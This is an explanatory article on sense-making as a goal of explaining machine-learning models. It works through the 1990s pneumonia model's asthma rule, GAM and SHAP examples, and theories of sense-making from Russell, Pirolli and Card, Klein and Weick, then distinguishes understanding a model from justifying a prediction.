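# Sense-making as a goal of explaining machine-learning models

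## A pneumonia model and the questions people ask about it

In machine-learning research, sense-making is the continuing process of turning surprising or scattered observations about a model into a working account that guides what to do next. The people who do it are mostly practitioners, who build, test, audit or maintain models. They want to know what a model has learned from its data and how it will behave on untested cases. A patient or a loan applicant usually wants the reasons for a single decision instead. A medical project from the 1990s that researchers still discuss shows why the practitioners' need is hard to meet.

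### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists, most of them in Pittsburgh, tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. They had records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, existing diseases, temperature, blood tests and chest X-ray results. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, training them on 9,847 patients and testing them on the other 4,352.

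One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches data for if-then statements a person can read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives examples of its rules. A patient younger than 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 counts as low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 counts as high risk. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalled a stranger rule from the program, that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying.

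The team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some straight to intensive care. That care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. So the rule described the records correctly but was a very poor guide to whom to send home, because asthmatics sent home would lose the treatment that had kept their death rate down.

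The data could not have warned anyone about this. Every patient in them had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They stated the assumption openly, and Ambrosino and colleagues had listed it as a limitation two years earlier. Asthma is a case where it plausibly fails. (The 1997 paper lists asthma among its variables and reports no finding about it; the story of the rule comes from Caruana's later accounts.)

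The most accurate model was a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. The rule learner was less accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the 2015 account of the project by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one pneumonia dataset, the neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model with one weight per input. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

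Nobody ever saw the asthma pattern inside a neural network. The network in the 1997 comparison had 63 inputs and about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues conceded that it was difficult to inspect such a network to see what it had learned. They instead reasoned from the data that if the rule learner had found the pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". This is sensible, but retellings can leave out that it was an inference. For instance, in *Who needs to know what, when?*, Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021) describe a neural network that learned about asthma and predicted hospital readmission.

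The team decided against using the neural networks on real patients and went ahead with logistic regression. They could have fixed the asthma problem by retraining the network without asthmatics or dropping the asthma input, but they worried about what else the network might have picked up. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, for example, a network might give them low risk scores without anyone noticing. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could find the asthma weight and change it from negative to zero or to a positive number. How much accuracy is lost by using the more readable model depends on the dataset. A gap of 0.09 in AUC is large, but on the 14,199 patients, Cooper and colleagues found the error rates of all eight models within one percentage point of each other, so the loss there was small.

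Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same records with a newer kind of readable model. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognised either of these two additional patterns, even though it had a readable rule learner. The old worry that there might be other such patterns was justified, and reading one model had not been enough to settle it.

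### A model as a function

A model trained on the pneumonia data is a function that takes 46 findings as input and returns a predicted probability of death. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes. Saying that a model "learned that asthma lowers risk" means that its output falls when the asthma input changes from no to yes and the other inputs stay the same. Nothing in the function represents early treatment, because treatment was not one of the inputs.

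Whether such a function is good depends on how people use it. Caruana gives the example of an insurer who wants to forecast deaths among patients who will receive the usual care. The low asthma score improves that forecast, so the insurer would be wrong to correct it.

A local explanation describes why the function gave one particular output, and a global explanation describes how it behaves over all inputs or a large group of them. Some models are simple enough that a person can read both kinds of explanation directly from them. For the rest, practitioners use post-hoc explanation, a separate procedure applied to a finished model to describe what it does.

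The newer model of 2015 belongs to the readable kind. It is a generalized additive model, or GAM, whose output is a sum of separate curves, mostly one per input:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve that turns the value of one input into a score. The left-hand side is the log-odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of 1/9 is −2.197, the baseline that Caruana and colleagues give for a death rate near 10%. Positive scores raise a patient's risk from that baseline, and negative scores lower it.

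A hypothetical patient is 45 years old, has asthma and fast breathing, and scores zero on all other findings. The age score comes from the published curve, and the scores for asthma and fast breathing are made up for this example.

| Term | Score (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.40 |
| Fast breathing | +0.30 |
| Sum | −2.567 |

The sum of −2.567 converts to a probability of $1/(1+e^{2.567})$, or 7.1%, which is below the average of about 10%. If the asthma score were zero, the sum would be −2.167 and the probability 10.3%, slightly above average. The asthma term alone therefore puts this patient below the average.

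The scores add up in log-odds, not percentage points. The asthma term lowers this patient's risk by about three percentage points, but it would lower the risk by ten for someone whose risk would otherwise be 50%.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, made this edit to the real pneumonia model, with a physician in the discussion. They changed the model so that having asthma no longer affected the score. They called the edit conservative because one could argue that asthmatics have an above-average risk. If asthma scored +0.40 instead of −0.40, the invented patient's predicted risk would be 14.6%.

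Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column from the data and retraining the model does not solve the problem. His 2015 paper with colleagues suggests why. Removing an input and retraining changes the curves of correlated inputs. Wheezing and chronic lung disease, both among the 46 findings, could each take over part of asthma's contribution, where nobody would think to look for it.

Each curve in a GAM is also a small global explanation. In the pneumonia model, the age score stays flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The heart-rate curve looked odd, with high risk at both ends and little in the middle, so the researchers checked the records and found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had stored every normal reading as zero, which no accuracy figure would have revealed.

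The full pneumonia model had 46 terms shown as single curves and ten that combine two inputs and appear as heat maps. A person can look through all 56. A second model, which predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues used local explanations instead, sorting the terms by how much each added to one patient's score. For one patient with a predicted readmission probability of 93%, the largest contributions came from 40 inpatient visits in total (+0.31) and 19 in the past year (+0.30).

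### Dividing the credit when the model is not a sum

Scores like these, which measure how much each input contributed to an output, are feature attributions. A GAM provides them directly. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of one input can depend on many of the others, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing credit among the inputs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed such a rule, called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It adapts the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one patient and its average output. *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, describes the result as a fair distribution of credit over the inputs.

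Two features are enough to see how it works. Suppose a model takes only asthma and high fever as inputs and gives these probabilities of death:

| | No fever | High fever |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 10% | 30% |
| Asthma | 6% | 10% |

Suppose also that the four kinds of patient are equally common, so that the average output is 14%. Fever adds 20 points for a patient without asthma but only 4 for a patient with it, so no single number describes the effect of fever. For a patient who has both, the output is 10%, four points below average, and the task is to divide those four points between fever and asthma.

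SHAP does this by revealing the features one at a time and averaging the output over those still unknown. If asthma is revealed first, the expected output falls by 6 points, from 14 to 8, the average of 6 and 10. Revealing the fever then raises it by 2, to 10. If fever is revealed first, the expected output rises by 6, from 14 to 20, the average of 30 and 10. Revealing asthma then lowers it by 10. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages the two, which gives asthma (−6 − 10)/2 = −8 and fever (2 + 6)/2 = +4. Adding these to the starting value gives the model's output, 14 − 8 + 4 = 10.

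For $d$ features the same idea gives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the expected output when one knows only the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those features come before $j$. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. One of these, as *midr* (2025) notes, is local accuracy, which means that the baseline and the contributions sum to the prediction. The cost is computation. With 46 features there are about 70 trillion subsets, so in practice people use approximations such as Kernel SHAP, or Tree SHAP for models made of decision trees.

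For a patient with asthma and no fever, whose output is 6%, the same calculation gives asthma a score of −4 instead of −8. Each score is correct for its own patient, but neither is "the effect of asthma" in this model. Getting a global picture from SHAP requires collecting and plotting the scores of many patients, which the standard SHAP software can do.

This difficulty disappears in a GAM without combined terms. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP then recovers the model's own curves, provided the unknown features are filled in as in the example above. Applied to the log-odds of the invented 45-year-old, SHAP would return the −0.40 for asthma shown in the table, as it would for every other asthmatic. In the paper's test of the default Kernel SHAP software, the scores fell almost exactly on the curve.

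### Two people, one model

A doctor treating that 45-year-old might ask why the model rated the patient as low risk. The table shows that asthma lowered the score by 0.40, age lowered it by 0.27, and fast breathing raised it by 0.30. This explanation is accurate about the model, but a doctor who sent the patient home because of it would be making the mistake that worried the team in the 1990s.

A developer looking at the same model asks what it has learned about asthma. One patient's scores are not enough to answer this. The developer is trying to form a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the system behaves that is good enough to predict what it will do with the next asthmatic, or with an asthmatic who is also 80 and feverish. Much of this comes from the asthma curve and any terms that combine asthma with something else. But the curve shows only that the score goes down. The team asked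 the doctors and learned that this was because of how hospitals treat asthmatics.

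## What sense-making means

The researchers who found the asthma pattern needed doctors to explain it, and the researchers who found the odd heart-rate curve had to go back to the records. Research on explanation takes its vocabulary for this kind of sense-making from four accounts, none of which is about machine-learning models. Two come from the design of information systems, one from studies of military experts and one from organisation theory. The accounts differ on who does the sense-making, how accurate the result has to be and whether the process ever ends.

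To compare them, suppose a data scientist sees that the heart-rate curve shows high risk at both ends, before anyone has discovered that the database stored normal readings as zero.

### The cost of finding a representation

*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defines sense-making as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer task-specific questions. Its main case comes from Xerox, where in 1989 a team had to design one general course on laser printers for technicians. The course had to cover 21 kinds of printer, each with 300 to 6,000 pages of manuals.

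They needed a schema, a grouping that people impose on examples to think about them together. Their schema was a template with slots for details such as a part's function and how it fails. The first version had no place for components or failures. The third had both but did not clearly separate subsystems from components, so two people could describe the same printer quite differently. The fourth version fixed this and was regular enough for a computer program to group similar entries.

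People filled in the template, noticed data that did not fit or slots that nobody used, and changed the template. Russell and colleagues call the misfit data and unused slots residue, and say that residue drives the search for a better representation. They report the same loop in every case they studied, including a class planning an algebra course and an analyst writing a monthly newsletter. The loop is so general that it is hard to think of a project it would not describe.

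In the data scientist's case, the zeros are the residue, meaning the data that don't fit her schema. The schema treats heart rate as one number, and a living patient cannot have a heart rate of zero. She can repair the schema by splitting the column in two, one recording whether the reading was normal and the other holding the number when it was not.

Such repairs take time, which is the paper's real subject. It breaks the total cost of a job into four parts:

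$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{FR}} + C_{\text{FD}} + C_{\text{IE}} + C_{\text{task}}$$

The work involves finding a representation (FR), finding the data to put in it (FD), filling it in (IE), and doing the task that the representation was for. At Xerox, extracting and encoding the data took over 75% of the project's time, but the designers could then compare two to three times as many properties of each printer as before. They estimated that a related tool for ordering topics let them try about ten times as many course outlines. When time is short enough, though, working by hand gives better results. A data scientist with one hour to check a model may be right to skim the default plots, while someone who will maintain the model for years has reason to build a better view of it.

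For people who repeat the same kind of task, Russell and colleagues borrow a biological model of how an animal decides which food is worth stopping for. Some invented numbers can show a surprising consequence of this model. Suppose a good plot yields 10 units of insight, a poor one yields 2, and each takes ten minutes to study.

| One plot of each kind turns up every | Study only the good plots | Study both kinds |
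|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes of searching | 10 units in 110 minutes (0.09 per minute) | 12 units in 120 minutes (0.10 per minute) |
| 10 minutes of searching | 10 units in 20 minutes (0.50 per minute) | 12 units in 30 minutes (0.40 per minute) |

Poor plots are worth studying when plots are scarce, but not when a new tool produces ten times as many good and poor ones. So someone whose software suddenly offers hundreds of explanations should become choosier. However, the model depends on the assumption that people can tell roughly how useful a plot will be before they study it, which is difficult when the plot is surprising.

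### Foraging for evidence

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who both worked on the Xerox paper, applied these ideas to intelligence analysts in 2005, using task analysis and recordings of people thinking aloud. Rojo, in *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, summarises their account as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, an analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts pieces into a schema. In the sense-making loop, the analyst uses the schema to build a mental model that fits the evidence, and revises the model when it does not fit.

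Foraging involves a trade-off between exploring widely, narrowing the collection down, and closely reading what remains, because each takes time from the others. The data scientist could glance at all 56 terms of the pneumonia model, pick out the few odd ones, or pull the patient records behind the heart-rate curve.

Pirolli and Card also worried about bias. Analysts can only keep a few hypotheses in mind at once. They tend to interpret new data as matching schemas they already have, and they neglect evidence against the hypothesis they favour. According to Rojo, the paper attributes most mistaken analyses to this neglect. It recommends tools that help people generate more hypotheses and look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

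One hypothesis about the heart-rate curve is that very slow and very fast heart rates are dangerous and ordinary ones are not, and another is that something is wrong with the data. The curve looks reasonable under both, so looking at it longer won't show which is right. But if the medical hypothesis were right, many patients would have heart rates in the middle of the range, and a count of the readings shows that none do.

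### Data and frames

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed their account of sense-making in research for the US Army. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) defines sense-making as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is a story, map or other structure that connects pieces of information. It affects what a person notices, which can in turn change the frame.

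The business blog Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* quotes a good example from a 2007 book chapter by Klein and others. Two helicopters collided during a night exercise, and a staff officer, Captain B., tried to work out why. At first he suspected the night-vision goggles. When he heard about bad weather, he blamed that instead. Then he learned that the helicopters had been flying below the clouds and that the one at the back was carrying a heavy load in a sling, which would have made it slow to stop. This was a better explanation, but he could not see why the least agile helicopter was at the back. The wind had shifted, and the group had switched to a landing approach it had never rehearsed, with a U-turn that required the loaded helicopter to go last.

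Captain B. replaced his frame several times, but people have other options. Sieck and colleagues list six activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing frames, seeking a frame and re-framing. The data scientist might start with the frame that extreme heart rates are dangerous and elaborate it by checking how steeply the risk rises above 120. When she finds no patients in the middle of the curve, she questions the frame. She could preserve it by deciding that people this ill rarely have an ordinary pulse, or compare it with the idea of a recording error. If neither explanation convinces her, she can seek a new frame by asking whoever runs the database. The answer leads her to re-frame the plot, because she now understands that the middle of the curve describes no patients.

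Preserving a frame is sometimes right, since odd data points are often errors. The danger is fixation, where someone keeps explaining away data that should have changed their mind. Commoncog reports that people build a frame on at most three or four data points, and that the earlier a bad data point enters, the harder it is to recover.

The early evidence for the theory comes from small studies. In one, Sieck and colleagues gave 12 army specialists, half of them novices, a series of 11 to 17 reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia, with some irrelevant messages mixed in. All 12 looked for connections between the messages, including the irrelevant ones. Across the project, experts were much more likely than others to ask good questions about evidence that did not fit. Twelve people is a small sample, but the result is a reason to worry about giving practitioners a page of plots and asking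 what they see.

The researchers also concluded that people can't realistically form a complete mental model of a complex, open system. Even experts rely on fragments, such as rules of thumb and local links between cause and effect. A practitioner who knows the pneumonia model well probably knows a few dozen facts such as "zero means normal" and would have trouble describing the whole function.

### Weick's seven properties

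Karl Weick's 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations* is more about how people keep acting in situations they only partly understand than about solving problems. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) brought his account into explanation research in *Sensible AI*, which summarises it as seven properties.

Sense-making depends on identity, because people prefer interpretations that let them keep a good opinion of themselves. A data scientist who is proud of catching data errors will suspect a data error sooner than a cardiologist would. It is social, because people adjust their conclusions to whoever they expect to judge them, even when nobody else is in the room. It is retrospective, because people find meaning by looking back at what has happened. Weick also calls it enactive, meaning that people create part of the situation they then have to understand, as the data scientist did by choosing which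 plots to draw and in what order.

Sense-making is also ongoing, so interruptions and moods affect what people remember and conclude. It relies on extracted cues, which are small details that people treat as representing the whole. The last property, which should worry explanation researchers most, is that people are driven by plausibility rather than accuracy, and usually settle for a good story that lets them get on with their work.

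"Slow and fast hearts are dangerous" is a very good story in this sense because it is easy to remember, it fits the curve, and colleagues are unlikely to object to it. On Weick's account, the data scientist might well accept it without investigating further.

Kaur and colleagues report some of Weick's reasons for putting plausibility ahead of accuracy. People have to filter information because there is too much to take in, and biased filtering can still be good enough for action. They also cannot tell whether their perceptions are accurate until after they have acted. These reasons are convincing for someone in an emergency, but much less so for a data scientist, who can check the database. People may rely on plausibility when they work with models, but it is a poor standard for judging whether they have understood one.

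### Where the accounts disagree

In three of the accounts, one person could in principle do all the sense-making. The Xerox project had several teams, but Russell and colleagues treat additional people mainly as a complication for their foraging model. For Weick, however, even someone working alone works for an imagined audience. The traditions have since moved closer together. In *Introduction to this special issue on sensemaking*, Pirolli and Russell (2011) note the rise of social and collaborative systems in human–computer interaction research.

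The disagreement about accuracy is smaller than it first looks. Pirolli and Card want a mental model that fits the evidence, and Klein's experts stop when the data and the frame agree. But a frame can fit all the data someone has looked at and still be wrong, as the medical story does until somebody counts the readings. Klein's account differs from Weick's mostly in what good sense-makers do with an anomaly. Russell and colleagues judge a representation by how much effort it takes and how well it serves the task.

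They also disagree about when sense-making ends. The printer course was a one-off task that ended when the team had its outline. In Klein's account, people stop once they are satisfied and start again when something no longer fits. For Weick, sense-making has no beginning or end. His view suits deployed models better than one-off tasks. If the hospital changes its software and starts storing normal heart rates as ordinary numbers, the data scientist's repaired columns stop working and her account of the curve no longer holds.

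### An objection to Weick

Weick's best-known case is a forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949. *Sensemaking Revisited* (Holt and Cornelissen, 2014) retells it to criticise the theory that grew out of it. Spotters in the plane had called it a "10 o'clock fire", meaning that the crew would control it by ten the next morning. The firefighters kept treating it as one until a smaller fire crossed the river and came towards them. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, told them to drop their tools. He then lit his own fire and lay down in the burnt patch, and the main fire passed around him. The others did not join him, and 13 of them died. In Weick's analysis, they could not give up their original frame, or the idea that firefighters carry tools and put fires out.

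Holt and Cornelissen argue that Weick's reading has become a frame that later researchers apply without questioning it. It treats sense as something useful that people produce by thinking and recover by looking back after a breakdown. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they answer that people also find sense through moods such as boredom, anxiety or awe, which can arise without a breakdown. Feelings of unease and dislocation, which Weick's reading counts as a loss of sense, can lead to new meanings.

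The critics' own article contains part of a reply. They acknowledge that Weick himself draws on Heidegger, and that he wants organisations to plan for surprise instead of trusting their ability to control events. His account also includes emotion, since interruptions provoke feelings that lead people to recall past events that felt similar. The theory does assume a purpose, but that is hardly a fault here, because a practitioner has a model to check.

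This does not account for moods that have no obvious trigger, and the objection seems right about those. A practitioner can feel uneasy about a model even when every plot looks fine. The pneumonia team's worry about the neural network was partly of this kind. The asthma rule started it, but the team was worried about patterns nobody had found yet. A theory in which sense-making starts only after a breakdown explains little of this unease.

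*Iceberg Sensemaking* raises a different difficulty, one that applies to all four accounts.

*Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022) sets out the position of interpretivist critics, who hold that data is inseparable from the values and practices of the people who produce it. For example, somebody decided which heart-rate readings counted as normal, and the heart-rate column records only that classification, not the measurement.

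### Seven claims about machine explanations

Kaur and colleagues turn each of Weick's properties into a claim about how people understand explanations of a model, and illustrate each claim with a short scenario.

| Property | Claim | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Given several explanations, people take in the ones that support a positive view of themselves | Two users work out why a platform removed their posts about COVID-19 |
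| Social | Differences in social setting affect how well explanations work | An eye-disease model built on American data fails in Thailand |
| Retrospective | Explanations harm sense-making if they arrive before people have thought about the prediction | A radiologist sees a prediction and its explanation together |
| Enactive | The order in which people see explanations affects what they understand | A police officer sends patrols to predicted crime hot spots |
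| Ongoing | Emotion from an interruption changes what people understand | The same officer sees public anger about an arrest before writing a report |
| Extracted cues | Highlighting different parts of an explanation leads to different understandings | Recruiters notice a candidate's smile and overlook a better-qualified rival |
| Plausibility over accuracy | Given plausible explanations, people are not inclined to look for the accurate one | The radiologist explains away a suspicious area at the edge of an X-ray |

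The paper contains no experiments, and it states that it does not claim the properties caused what happened in the scenarios. It does cite earlier experiments in which people over-trusted models after seeing explanations. These experiments are mostly relevant to the last claim.

In the Thai scenario, the photographs varied in quality and patients had not planned for a same-day referral to a distant specialist. These are good reasons for a model to fail in a new country, but they have little to do with explanations. The radiologist scenario is more convincing. It uses real saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, from a study of models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The maps showed that a model sometimes relied on the left and right markers on the X-rays. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that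 will not hold in use. The researchers noticed the problem in the maps, but the imagined radiologist looks at the same maps and decides that the patient must have moved. This plausibly happens, though a scenario cannot show how often.

The claims also differ in how easily they could be refuted. The claim that order "affects" understanding would be true if order had any effect in any direction. The retrospective claim predicts harm, so an experiment could refute it. Half the participants would write down their own guess before seeing the explanation.

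### Why better explanations might never be enough

From these claims, Kaur and colleagues conclude that current approaches "will always fall short" of helping people use models reliably for decisions. Set out in steps, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to help people use a model reliably.
2. Whether it does so depends on the reader's identity, colleagues, experience and situation, as well as on what the explanation contains.
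3. Current research tries to improve the explanation itself.
4. A better explanation does not change or account for the reader's circumstances.
5. So improving the explanation alone will always fall short.

Their example is a doctor who receives a predicted diagnosis and a list of the symptoms that most influenced it. The explanation leaves out that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the model had little training data on similar patients, and that nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family.

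Premise 2 is hard to deny, and the asthma pattern, which made sense only with the doctors' help, supports it.

Premise 4 is the weak one. The shortage of training data is a fact about the model's history, so a better explanation could report it. No account of the model could contain the nurses' observation, but some of the paper's own proposals, such as showing the doctor similar patients with different diagnoses, are improvements to explanations. The claim of "always" is true only if "explanation" means roughly what current tools produce.

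The Xerox case also counts against playing down the artefact, because changing the template greatly changed what the same people could find out. Similarly, the GAM revealed patterns in the pneumonia data that the 1990s team had missed. It is still true, more modestly, that a good explanation is not sufficient for good use. This matters to people who build explanation tools, but somewhat less to a practitioner who wants to know what a model has learned, since more of that answer is in the model itself.

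The paper also states that sense-making "subsumes interpretability" because both aim at understanding and sense-making takes in more of the context. This is true if it means that explanations are one of many inputs to a person's understanding, but it is doubtful as a claim about the two concepts. The paper quotes a definition of interpretability as a model's ability to present itself in understandable terms, whereas sense-making is something people do. A related definition in the paper requires an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the model, but Weick's sense-making can succeed by its own standard with a plausible story that is false. Sense-making therefore cannot include everything interpretability requires, because it leaves out faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes.

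### Borrowing from organisations that avoid disasters

Kaur and colleagues look for solutions in high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work and have avoided catastrophes. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants are standard examples. Weick and others credited these organisations with five habits: they watch constantly for small failures, resist simple labels, pay close attention to day-to-day operations, train to recover from emergencies, and listen to whoever knows the situation best, whatever their rank.

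The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how a simple label can mislead people. Holt and Cornelissen recount that a burst of debris appeared at the left wing 82 seconds into the launch. NASA staff classed it as "in-family", their term for a problem they had met before and understood. They had not understood it, and the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth.

The paper draws four design ideas from these habits:

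- **Seamful design** shows people some of a system's complexity instead of hiding it. A diagnosis tool might prompt a doctor to look at patients with similar inputs and different diagnoses.
- **Inducing skepticism** means giving people reasons to ask questions. Software could list the features that mattered least instead of those that mattered most, or point out cases where the model is unsure. A novice on the team can do the same by asking an expert to explain an output.
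- **Adversarial design** builds in disagreement. Several people look at the same output in different contexts, so that one of them is more likely to raise the alarm.
- **Continuous monitoring and feedback** lets people throughout an organisation report failures after deployment, and relies on those closest to the work to explain them.

Most of these would have helped with the heart-rate curve. Showing how many patients each part of the curve was based on would have revealed the gap immediately, and a nurse who entered the readings could have explained it in a sentence.

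The paper does not test whether its ideas work with machine-learning systems. Its argument from high-reliability organisations is also weaker than it sounds, because researchers picked those organisations for their success. The paper does not report how many organisations had the same five habits and failed anyway, so it cannot show whether the habits prevent disasters.

Russell and colleagues found that people changed representations to reduce the effort their work took, whereas most of the four ideas deliberately increase it. A second reviewer takes time, and so does a prompt that makes a doctor stop and think. Someone who sees the same prompt forty times a day will probably learn to click past it. Kaur and colleagues recognise the risk of overloading people, but they don't say how to decide which outputs deserve the extra effort.

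## Understanding a model and justifying a prediction

A doctor using a diagnosis tool and the developer who maintains it would both say they want an explanation, but they want it for different purposes. The way to tell whether the explanation has worked also differs.

| | Understanding a model | Justifying a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Behaviour over many inputs, including untested ones | One output |
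| Usual asker | A practitioner | The person affected, or someone who has to act on the output |
| Usual time | Before release, and again when the data or the model changes | After the output exists |
| Success | The asker can predict what the model will do next | The asker has good grounds for accepting the output or challenging it |
| Failure | A confident belief that is wrong for new inputs | A bad output that nobody challenges, or a good one that nobody can defend |

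According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), developers mostly want explanations for quality assurance, as they test, debug and evaluate a system and try to make it more robust. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) puts methods for answering their question in a separate group, headed "What has the model learned?" These methods give information about a whole trained model or one of its parts.

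In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) similarly distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to release it. Their paper introduced LIME, a popular local explanation method. LIME slightly varies one input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

The two goals also arise at different times. In 2019, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 people at a large technology and consulting company who had all explained a text-analysis system to someone else. Questions about the models came up during development, during trials for clients and after deployment. Many therefore arose before anyone had received a decision to complain about. The study did not include clients or end users, who might have described different needs.

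Every row of the table has exceptions. A developer who sees one absurd output will want to know where it came from, and a regulator may care about a lender's decisions as a whole rather than any particular one.

### Reasons to believe an output

People use "justification" to mean either reasons to believe that an output is correct or an account of how the model reached it. One can exist without the other. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's low income to predict that she will default. An employee then finds that she missed four loan payments last year, which the model had no record of. The missed payments are a good reason to believe the prediction, but they had nothing to do with how the model made it. The pneumonia model's asthma score, by contrast, accurately explains the output but is a bad reason to send anyone home.

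Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, were mainly interested in reasons to believe. Their software writes a short text for people who know nothing about machine learning, and they describe the text as being about the evidence rather than the model. It still uses the model's own weights. For a linear model, it calculates two numbers for each feature $i$ and predicted class $y$:

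$$\text{Effect}_{yi} = \theta_{yi}\,x_i \qquad \text{Importance}_{yi} = \theta_{yi}\,\bar{x}_{yi}$$

Here $\theta_{yi}$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ is its value in this case, and $\bar{x}_{yi}$ is its average value among training examples of that class. A feature with a weight of 2 and an average value of 3 has an importance of 6, but if its value in this case is only 0.1, its effect is 0.2. The software's term for this is "missing evidence", because the model made its prediction without the support it normally has. A feature with low importance and a large effect is "exceptional evidence". Either kind of evidence can make a reader suspicious of a prediction.

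Biran and McKeown tested the texts with a model that predicted whether share prices would rise over ten business days. They recruited 33 people online who had no special experience of investing. The participants answered 1,948 questions about anonymised shares. For each share, they saw the model's prediction, sometimes with a chart of the features' effects, a text, or both, and decided whether to buy.

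| Shown with the prediction | Correct choices | Agreement with the model | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% | 85.2% | 2.54 |
| Chart | 28.7% | 81.9% | 3.17 |
| Text | 29.1% | 84.0% | 3.21 |
| Chart and text | 32.2% | 81.3% | 3.38 |

People given a justification chose better and followed the model slightly less often, as they should if the justification gives them grounds for doubt. But even the best group did much worse than a coin toss. People seem to have been too cautious, and missed most of the shares that rose. The experiment also doesn't show whether people understood the model, because Biran and McKeown did not ask them what it would predict for another share.

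Someone who receives a single prediction can be satisfied with very little explanation. Biran and McKeown cite an earlier study of film recommendations in which people liked simple reasons, such as the presence of a favourite actor, but rated a full graph of similar users worse than no explanation. A developer trying to find out why the system recommends the wrong films would probably prefer the graph.

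### Accounts of how a decision came about

Some researchers distinguish justifying a model's output from explaining how the model reached it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, define an explanation as a factual account of the process that led to a decision. In their terms, a justification gives reasons that the person affected could find reasonable. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was below the threshold, she can still ask who set the threshold and why. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, object that current approaches to explaining AI systems mostly describe the system.

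Tajouri and colleagues' main case is Parcoursup, the platform that has matched French school-leavers to university places since 2018. The education ministry can describe the matching algorithm and argue that it complies with the law. But rejected applicants mostly complain that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. About 23,000 appeals a year go to the regional education authorities. An accurate description of the algorithm does not answer these applicants' complaint, and a better description would not help them much.

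This demand for acceptable reasons applies more to decisions than to predictions. A prediction that a loan applicant will default turns out to be right or wrong. The decision to refuse the loan also depends on how much risk the lender is willing to take, and explaining the model is not enough to justify that level of risk.

Tajouri and colleagues offer a sample justification in which the bank says that its threshold follows its credit policy, statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and protects applicants from debts they cannot afford. This may well be true, but a bank could use the same justification to defend almost any threshold, so an applicant who accepts it learns very little about whether the threshold applied to her is a good one.

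### Four purposes of explanation

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), a survey by Adadi and Berrada, gives a popular list of reasons people seek explanations. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) summarises them as justifying decisions, controlling a system, improving a model and discovering new knowledge.

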